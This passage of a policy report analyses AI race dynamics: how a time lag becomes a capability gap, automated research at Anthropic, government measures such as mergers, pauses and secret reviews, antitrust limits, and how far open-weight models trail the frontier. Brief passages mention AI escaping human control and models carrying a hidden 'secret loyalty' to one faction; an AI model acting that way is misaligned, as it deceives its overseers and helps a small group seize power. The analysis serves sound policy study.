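The leader has better AI researchers at every moment, but this does not lengthen its lead in time. When the follower reaches a level the leader has already passed, its AI researchers are as good as the leader's were then, so it improves from there as quickly as the leader did. This holds whenever a developer's pace depends only on its own capability. Automated research is commonly said to widen any existing lead. It does widen the capability gap if progress accelerates, but the follower stays the same length of time behind unless the leader has some further advantage.

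More compute or better researchers would be such an advantage. Suppose both developers start together, but one has enough extra compute to improve 25 percent faster at every level. It reaches A = 2 at t = 0.4 and A = 10 at t = 0.72, while the other reaches those levels at t = 0.5 and t = 0.9. The lag grows from zero to 0.18 units, or about nine weeks if a unit is a year. A follower with no better staff, and no more compute than the leader had at the same stage, can shrink the lag only by copying the leader's work.

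The developer with the best model may not have the most chips. OpenAI, for example, had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes Anthropic's scenario for full self-improvement, in which compute is the only limit on the pace. In that scenario, a follower with more compute could overtake the leader. Even if it didn't, a follower five weeks behind would still reach superintelligence five weeks after the leader, unless the leader used that time to stop it.

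### What a lag of four months is worth

A lag converts into a capability gap if the measure of capability doubles at a known rate:

gap = 2^(lag / doubling time)

The most widely used rate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures how long skilled people take to do a large set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months in November. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. At that rate, a developer four months behind would have a model with a horizon of about 12.5 hours, shorter by a factor of 2.2.

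The table gives the gap for three lags, first at METR's doubling time and then at two faster ones.

| Lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 4.7 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 3.8 times | 15 times | 128 times |

A one-month doubling time is plausible. Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling every six months or so in early 2025, and guessed that full automation would initially cut this to a month or two. The middle column does not require an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even if it never accelerates further. If the current pace tripled, a four-month lag would amount to a factor of ten.

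Time horizons measure task length, though, not general intelligence, so a model that can handle tasks twice as long is not twice as intelligent. Most of the tasks also have checkable answers, which developers can use directly in training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR has begun to test such work by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the leader's and a follower's models both fail at an important task, the leader's longer time horizon gives it little advantage there.

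The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reruns METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. It reports that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The conversion uses only the doubling time, so a 10 percent error would put the four-month gap between 2.0 and 2.4.

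A larger doubt is that horizons on test tasks may not match those on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, four months will be worth less in practice than the table suggests.

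The gap can also be measured in software efficiency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a developer's algorithms become about four times as efficient each year with people doing the research. At that rate, a leader's algorithms would be 1.6 times as efficient as those of a follower four months behind. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in an AI policy newsletter, considers how a much larger automated workforce might change this rate. If gains grew in proportion to a tenfold increase in researchers, efficiency would rise fortyfold a year and the same lag would leave the leader 3.4 times as efficient. The essay finds that unlikely, because people may already have found most of the practical gains. If automation only doubled the yearly gain, the ratio would be 2, and with a 20 percent boost it would be 1.7. On this measure, a follower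 four months behind would still be fairly close in most cases.

### How much AI research is automated now

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, estimates that the company's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude led a task if it did most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully on its own, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it.

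Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) explains that Claude then examined how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Anthropic was therefore using its own product to assess that product. The rise in automation since February is probably real, because Anthropic used the same method for both figures, but the exact level is less certain.

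A high share of automated tasks does not by itself show that research has become faster. METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks, using internal performance data and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of it.

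It falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models. That could mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals and that its lead over them is growing. But the range is too wide to tell, and rivals may also have unreleased models that METR did not see. Outsiders also cannot check much of the case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

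Some observers extrapolate from these figures to full automation within about a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, quotes a projection in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the first ones were. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) makes a more modest claim. It judges it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, although it agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

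### Why experts read the same evidence differently

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automated AI research with participants from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society. Those with strong views either expected rapid progress to very advanced AI or expected a slower course and an early plateau. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) traces the disagreement to different ideas about how research works.

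In the scenario where *r* is above one, automation multiplies productivity tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold, and soon overcomes any remaining bottleneck. In the scenario where *r* is below one, automation grows in the same way, but each improvement yields too little to sustain the next, so progress fizzles out.

A third picture comes from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science about how much a system gains when only part of it gets faster. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by

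1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to help with much of the work that people still lead, which fits Anthropic's figure for collaboration. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly, research could be at most ten times as fast without such help. Some participants expected AI to automate coding and experiments while people still devised whole research programmes, and that slower work would always limit the speed of research.

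In the last scenario, which the workshop report calls an "expanding pie", people keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Progress might be very fast, but human researchers would remain central to it.

These scenarios would affect the number of competitors differently. A compounding explosion would turn a short lag into a very large gap, while a fizzle would let followers catch up. If people remain the bottleneck, as in the last two scenarios, a developer could keep its lead by employing the best researchers, and a rival could reduce that lead by hiring them away.

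Toner and colleagues doubted that new data would settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away evidence against its view. In 2025, for example, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Some participants took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while others blamed the software tools and expected the problem to disappear soon. Progress on the tasks that AI has already automated is just as ambiguous, since those may be the easiest to describe and check.

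METR's assessment of Anthropic gave the workshop the kind of evidence it had hoped for, and it has narrowed the dispute without ending it. Davidson, who had helped to develop the theory, concluded that full automation was closer than he had thought. He changed his mind less about whether progress would then keep accelerating, and he still thinks it could go either way. A doubling of the pace of progress with no acceleration in the supply of compute rules out the view that compute is already a strict limit, but not the view that it will become a limit later, which he had always considered more plausible.

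### Software, chips and factories

AI could speed up other parts of AI development besides software. Davidson and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in chip technology, where AI designs better chips and the machines that make them, and one in chip production, where robots build more factories. They expect AI to automate software first, since the work is entirely virtual and developers have their own data on how they do it. Robots would probably come last.

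| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI developers | About three months to train a new model | About 50 percent |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers and equipment makers | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | About 65 percent |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80 percent |

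The percentages are rough and don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and war. They rise down the table because physical production has weaker diminishing returns. Twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots, as long as raw materials last. The loops also add to one another, so the chance of acceleration with all three is about 90 percent.

If an intelligence explosion needs only better software, it favours whoever already has the best algorithms and the most chips. Most AI compute is in the United States, and Davidson and colleagues think one country or even one company could pull very far ahead. If AI must also improve the chips, developers depend on semiconductor firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and those firms would gain influence over the pace of progress. If progress requires many new factories, power spreads to mining, construction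 and energy companies as well. Countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, would have a much better chance of taking part.

Slower loops also give followers time to catch up. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, until better chips and more factories restart progress more gradually. A follower four months behind the leader would become much less capable than the leader during the burst. But if it could keep operating, it would have its own burst four months later and reach the same plateau. The number of competitors would appear to collapse and then recover, and the next stage would depend on who could obtain the new chips.

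That recovery might not happen if software can still improve a great deal. Davidson and colleagues estimate very roughly that it could become a trillion times more efficient before reaching physical limits. In their rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold over months and shortens the delays in the other two loops. The leader would then begin the industrial phase with far better technology than anyone else, perhaps before any pause long enough for others to catch up.

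### Dependence on investors, suppliers and customers

These models assume that a developer can decide alone what to do with its AI. Critics object that a leading developer has to keep raising money, renting chips and finding customers, and that each of these gives somebody else influence over its decisions. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft's support helped him return. A developer that wanted to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres would need more such partners than OpenAI had then.

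Serving customers also uses compute that could go to research. To earn enough for the next round of data centres, a leader may need banks, hospitals and software companies to build its models into their work, which takes time and usually some adaptation. If revenue grows more slowly than the forecasts assume, the leader can buy less compute, run fewer experiments and improve more slowly. Competition could also hold down the prices of its automated workers.

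Some of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues also thought the need for revenue would lead developers to release models that can do AI research. One, a start-up founder, argued that people overestimate the chance of secrecy, because developers have to show investors growing revenue and holding a model back is expensive. Seven interviewees thought governments might step in to stop a developer from keeping such models to itself. However, another suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research that would otherwise take $1 million in salaries, in which case a developer would gain more by using the model than by selling access to it.

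A developer may not have to choose between earning revenue and keeping the best research tool from rivals. One interviewee expected companies to keep their largest models and sell cheaper ones trained from them. Investors and suppliers may also not want to slow down a leader whose success would make them rich. And the leader may not need new money during a software explosion. Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September would cover about two years of costs at the third-quarter rate, even with no revenue. That is much longer than an explosion lasting several months, although OpenAI would have more trouble because its losses are larger.

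The objection is therefore much stronger if progress depends on new chips and factories, which a developer cannot build from its reserves, than if software alone is enough. It is also more about who controls the leader than how many rivals it has, since a company that answers to its shareholders and the owner of the data centers it rents can still be the only one at the frontier.

Suppliers could affect the number of competitors more directly by choosing whom they supply. A chip maker or cloud company that fears depending on a single buyer has reason to supply several developers, which would help followers keep pace. But some suppliers also develop their own models. If using compute for research became far more valuable than renting it out, Google might keep its new chips for its own models instead of renting them to Anthropic.

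## Governments that license, merge or take over developers

A government can push an AI developer out of contention, and has far more power to do so than a cloud company that stops renting the developer chips. It might do this deliberately, to limit a dangerous technology to a few trusted organizations, or accidentally, if a safety rule costs small developers more than they can afford.

### Six measures, from weakest to strongest

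The legal powers in the table are those of the United States, home to all three leading developers.

| Measure | Effect on the number of competitors | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only large firms can meet | Keeps out newcomers and hardly affects the leaders | A new law |
| Preferred access and contracts | Strengthens the chosen developers, so others may slowly fall behind | Mostly existing purchasing powers, plus money from Congress |
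| Secrecy orders | Makes it harder for followers to learn from the leaders | Existing law for patents, nuclear weapons and exports; a new law for AI research in general |
| Control of compute | Removes developers that cannot get enough chips | Existing law for defence needs and chip exports; a new law for anything broader |
| Forced merger | Turns several competitors into one | A new law |
| Public ownership | None, unless the government combines what it buys | A new law and fair compensation, or a voluntary sale |

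Rules raise F, the yearly cost of staying at the frontier. If a market supports three developers that each spend $20 billion a year, audits and tests that cost each of them another $200 million a year would reduce the number it supports to 2.97. But Z.ai last reported spending about $200 million a year on research compute, so the same rules would be a much larger burden for a developer of that size.

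Preferred access is already common. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, test their models before release, sometimes in classified settings. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the office also shares information that helps them improve their products. This arrangement is useful to the three companies, but hardly enough to drive competitors out of the market.

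Secrecy would hurt followers more. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can forbid inventors to disclose what is in a patent application, but a developer can avoid this by not applying for a patent. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory. No equivalent law covers AI. If one did, followers would lose one of the ways they learn about better algorithms, and the cost of matching an older model would fall more slowly.

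The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Congress has to renew periodically, lets the president prioritise defence orders and direct scarce materials to them. A president could try to use it to give one project priority for new AI chips. Other developers would keep the chips they had but would soon fall behind. Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling each year. At that rate, a rival whose supply stopped growing would, after one year, have a quarter of the compute it needed to keep up.

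A merger of all five leading American developers would reduce the number of projects within about three months of the lead from three to one. The number within seven months would fall from at least seven to between three and five, because the Chinese developers would remain. The merged project would have had about three and a half times as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, so it might also pull further ahead of the Chinese developers. The nearest American precedent is the railways, which President Wilson took over in 1917, using a power Congress had given him the year before, and ran as one system until 1920.

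The Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills in 1952. The Constitution also requires fair payment for property that the government takes. At investors' valuations, Anthropic and OpenAI alone would cost about $2.75 trillion.

Public ownership need not change the number of competitors. The US government took a stake of about a tenth in the chip maker Intel in 2025, and Intel still competes. A government could buy shares in several AI developers and let them keep competing, or it could add a competitor by starting its own project. Even partial ownership draws political criticism. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accused Republicans of hypocrisy for giving the government stakes in private companies. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the free-market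 R Street Institute, described calls for public ownership as a product of every major technological revolution.

### The case for a single project

The best-known argument for a government-led project is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected AI to automate AI research within a few years, and superintelligence with decisive military value to follow soon after. He thought it absurd that a government would leave superintelligence to a start-up, and compared this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

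Security comes first in his argument. If Chinese intelligence can steal the leading developer's model weights or main research ideas, that developer has no lead, and he did not believe that a private company could keep a determined state out. He wants a long lead because it leaves time for safety. A project that is a year or two ahead can stop for some months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its systems are under control, while one that is a month or two ahead probably cannot. Several American companies at nearly the same level would each have only the shorter lead, however far ahead of China they were.

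Aschenbrenner also argued that a government should command a superintelligence, rather than a company. He reasoned that a chief executive answers to a board at most, whereas a president answers to courts, elections and Congress, and a military chain of command has long experience of controlling dangerous weapons. He imagined the companies agreeing, under pressure, to a relationship like the one between the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin, rather than being nationalised outright. A few hundred top researchers would move to a secure site. He predicted some version of this by 2027 or 2028.

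In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to reach human-level AI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. More recently, the case for government control has also come from the left. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not be in the hands of oligarchs. He objects to private power over people's jobs and freedom, so his argument would apply even if China had no AI industry.

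### Forethought's doubts

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if the West had one AGI project instead of several. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

Merging developers would reduce domestic racing, though perhaps by less than expected. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Competition also improves safety in some ways, because companies look for flaws in their rivals' systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

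Merging American developers could ease the race with China or intensify it. Pooling compute should lengthen the American lead, which would make it easier to slow down later. If a merged project worked 25 percent faster, it would make 15 months' worth of progress in a year and gain three months on China. But China might merge its own developers in response and cancel the gain. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project, and China might try to slow it too, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop when it mattered most.

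A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a far more attractive target and would probably be attacked sooner. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it would have more staff and buildings to infiltrate. Forethought suspects that a merger would do more to stop ordinary thieves than to stop China, which has the means to attack and would have more reason to.

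Concentration of power is the deciding argument against merging developers into a single project. Competing companies have to sell good models at a reasonable price, while a single project could keep its best systems to itself. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to detect a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition in a model to serve one person or faction. The project would also work closely with the president, which would remove an independent centre of power. These changes would make it easier for a small group to seize control of the country, possibly permanently.

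Letting private companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them could reduce the danger, as could a law forbidding the project to lobby or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that these limits would hold, because they would depend on policy that such a powerful project might ignore. Competing companies, by contrast, restrain each other because their survival depends on it.

Its best guess is that a single project would be worse than several, but it calls this very uncertain and describes the analysis as a rough research note. It states much more confidently that nobody should feel sure a merger would be good. It also says that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen.

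The disagreement with Aschenbrenner depends on three judgements that could change. The first is whether the government can secure several companies as well as one. Forethought sees no reason why not, but admits it has no special expertise. The second is how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, but a reader who puts it at 50 percent should care less about a coup and more about any extra months for safety work. The third is whether regulation can slow a race between companies, which Forethought considered quite feasible. Nearly two years later, Congress has passed no such law, which makes the alternative to a merger look worse than it did in 2024.

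Some people favour a single project because they expect one anyway and would rather plan it early. Forethought argues that a single project is not inevitable, since high training costs need not leave only one developer and governments can involve themselves deeply through contracts without merging developers.

Governments could also use their power to keep the number of competitors up. One proposal would force the leading developer to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute grew about tenfold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so at that pace the rule would keep any rival that could afford the weights within about a year of the leader. It wouldn't help today's closest followers, which are only months behind, but it would matter a great deal if automated research let one developer get far ahead of the rest.

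### What Washington has done

In practice, the US government has mostly used the weaker measures. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a review process for frontier models, and on August 4 the White House presented the resulting framework to a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, so Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, relies on descriptions from people familiar with it. Developers can voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework apparently covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, and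 the tests behind that decision may be secret.

During the review, the developer's own staff would have limited access to the model. This could slow a leading developer slightly, because it could not fully use its newest model for research. However, officials asked for models that were close to launch, and by then a developer may have used the model internally for months.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Its six signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI, so it covered the five leading American developers and their main chip supplier. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed that companies should have

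- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator; and
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this.

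The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. These terms don't limit how fast they may train or release models, so each company still benefits from being first. The accord is not legally binding, although Trump called it morally binding. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies already followed several of the practices. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only a start, while Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

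The NSA has gone further in one field, mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress in it. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it, but VandeHei was not sure that all of them had paused. Sources in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, said that all three had, Anthropic since October and Google since November.

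The agency is now considering stricter rules under which people in the industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the NSA would see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The US government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and its attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s failed. OpenAI's Sam Altman has nevertheless said the government is right to make these decisions.

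Cryptography is a small part of AI research, so the pause hardly changes who is ahead. But the companies seem to have complied with a request that had no clear legal force. If the NSA asked the same three companies to pause automated AI research, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. Restrictions on only the leaders increase the number of close competitors, at least while the restrictions last.

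VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, though he does not name them or their developers, and he compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the United States already has a kind of licensing without a licensing law, and a developer refused permission might have no court to appeal to and no published standard to cite. Forethought worried about hidden government influence over a single project, but some influence of this kind may exist while several companies still compete.

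### Whether safety rules protect the leaders

Smaller developers complained about the August framework even though it was voluntary. Only a handful of companies took part in the discussions, and some developers feared that customers would prefer government-approved models. Makers of open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit their models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the process a de facto licensing regime. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put oversight in a civilian agency, objected mainly to the secrecy.

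Accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, intensified when the leaders of AI companies asked for stricter rules. On November 30 Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the companies, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He also wanted a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one, and suggested giving the government power to block training or release. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but that those costs are too high for the many small custom models that businesses use.

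The companies have an interest in the outcome. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) identifies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the most vocal developers on regulation, and notes that competitors such as Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, have pushed back. Rules written with those five in mind could easily suit them better than anyone else.

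But the business in Sacks's example, which adapts a small model for its own use, is a user rather than a frontier competitor. Developers at the frontier spend billions a year, and an audit would add little to their costs. The danger is greatest for developers in between, such as a start-up with a new method and a few hundred million dollars. A law could exempt developers below some level of spending or capability, although safety advocates point out that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and modify them.

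The August framework's exemption for open-weight models also works against the leaders, because it spares many of the developers trying to catch up with them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

If Amodei's proposed pause applied to everyone, each developer would wait equally long and the lag in months might stay the same, but slower progress would make that lag a smaller gap. For example, if the pause lengthened the doubling time from 1.8 to 3.6 months, a four-month lag would mean a gap of 2.2 times instead of 4.7. If the pause applied only in the United States, a Chinese developer could gain up to three months with each new generation of models. Neither result seems like a way for Anthropic to protect its lead.

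### Competition law

American competition law, by contrast, limits both mergers and agreements between rivals. Felstead (2025) explains its three main prohibitions in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids mergers that harm competition. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means, and Section 1 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most agreements, but they usually condemn an agreement to restrict output without looking at its effects.

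This makes a joint slowdown legally risky. Felstead considers four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities:

| Version | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself to pause | Low, because Section 1 requires an agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause together | High, because it looks like an agreement to restrict output |
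| Each developer promises a shared auditor to pause if anyone's model fails | Uncertain, though objective tests would help the defence |
| The law requires everyone to pause | None |

Amodei first called for a slower pace on September 12, and Altman agreed within hours. Nine days later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. xAI has been called SpaceXAI since its merger. By Felstead's reasoning, the outcome will depend largely on whether the companies made an agreement or only said similar things in public. A White House accord that limited the pace of development might have led to the same accusation, since a president's approval does not by itself exempt companies from antitrust law.

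The same rules could block a form of consolidation that OpenAI once promised. Its charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help it. Felstead thinks it would probably be legal for OpenAI to stop competing, because a company can make that decision on its own. Helping would require an agreement with the other project, which a court might see as two rivals restricting output together.

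If the US government wanted fewer developers, Congress could exempt a merger or a joint pause from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already gives companies some protection from antitrust suits when they make voluntary agreements for national defence at the government's request. Without such protection, any rival or customer with a plausible claim of harm can sue, and private plaintiffs bring most American antitrust cases.

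## Open-weight models and how quickly followers catch up

A government cannot recall a model once its weights are public, though it can block a merger or hold back an unreleased model. Each open release gives every other developer a better starting point. How much that helps depends on what they can do with the weights and how far the published models trail the leader.

### What a download gives a follower

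Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run the model in private, study its inner workings and train it further. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the federal testing office CAISI downloaded the model, which Z.ai had published in June, and ran it on rented cloud servers rather than through Z.ai's own service. Z.ai could not monitor, change or switch off that copy.

Running a top model is expensive, but far cheaper than training one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which a university or a medium-sized company could rent. Running enough copies of the model to replace a large research staff would take many more chips.

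An open-weight download leaves out most of what went into making the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Some developers do release more, such as a Swiss public consortium that published a national model's weights, data and training code. The downloaded files do reveal the model's architecture, which is needed to run it, and Moonshot publishes papers about some of its methods. But a developer that wants to build a larger successor still needs its own training data and compute, and a good deal of know-how.

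A downloaded model can help with some of that work. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) ranks Kimi K3 alongside Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, at writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Researchers need such programs whenever they test a new architecture. *Import AI 465* (Clark) describes a demonstration in which Kimi K3 also wrote a compiler, which turns AI code into instructions for chips. The compiler matched or beat standard tools on the tests it supported. Moonshot did not say that it had used any of this to train its own models. A follower could also have paid for Fable 5, but Anthropic could then cut off its access, which no one can do with a model the follower has downloaded.

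### The measured lags

Researchers usually estimate the lag by taking the best open model and finding how much earlier a closed model (one that people can use only through its developer's service) first reached the same level. Epoch AI did this in October 2025 with its index of general capability and found an average lag of 3.5 months since the start of 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For a few weeks in 2024 there was no lag, because Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model.

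Epoch AI's later figure of four months covers January to May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The leading closed model was ahead by an average of 8 index points on the same day. The test favors open models, because one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5 percent of resampled scores. If it had to have the higher score outright, the lag would be six months. The earlier estimate of three months used a slightly different method, so the rise to four may not mean that open models fell further behind.

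CAISI (2026) found a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from April 2026. Its method comes from school testing. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out close to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, it looked about as good as models that were two months old. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as a six-month-old OpenAI model.

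In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. On a simulated attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has far fewer tests of that kind.

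Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was no closer to the leading closed models by Epoch AI's measure. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* rated it comparable to closed models from six to seven months earlier. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete exploits on its own. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but independent evidence is consistent with their finding. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

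The newest estimate of the lag is also one of the shortest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind on December 1.

| Source | Date | Open model | Tests | Lag |
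|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Average since 2023 | General index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Average for January to May | General index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some tests private | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four fields, one test private | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
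| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 2 months at release, 3 by December 3 |

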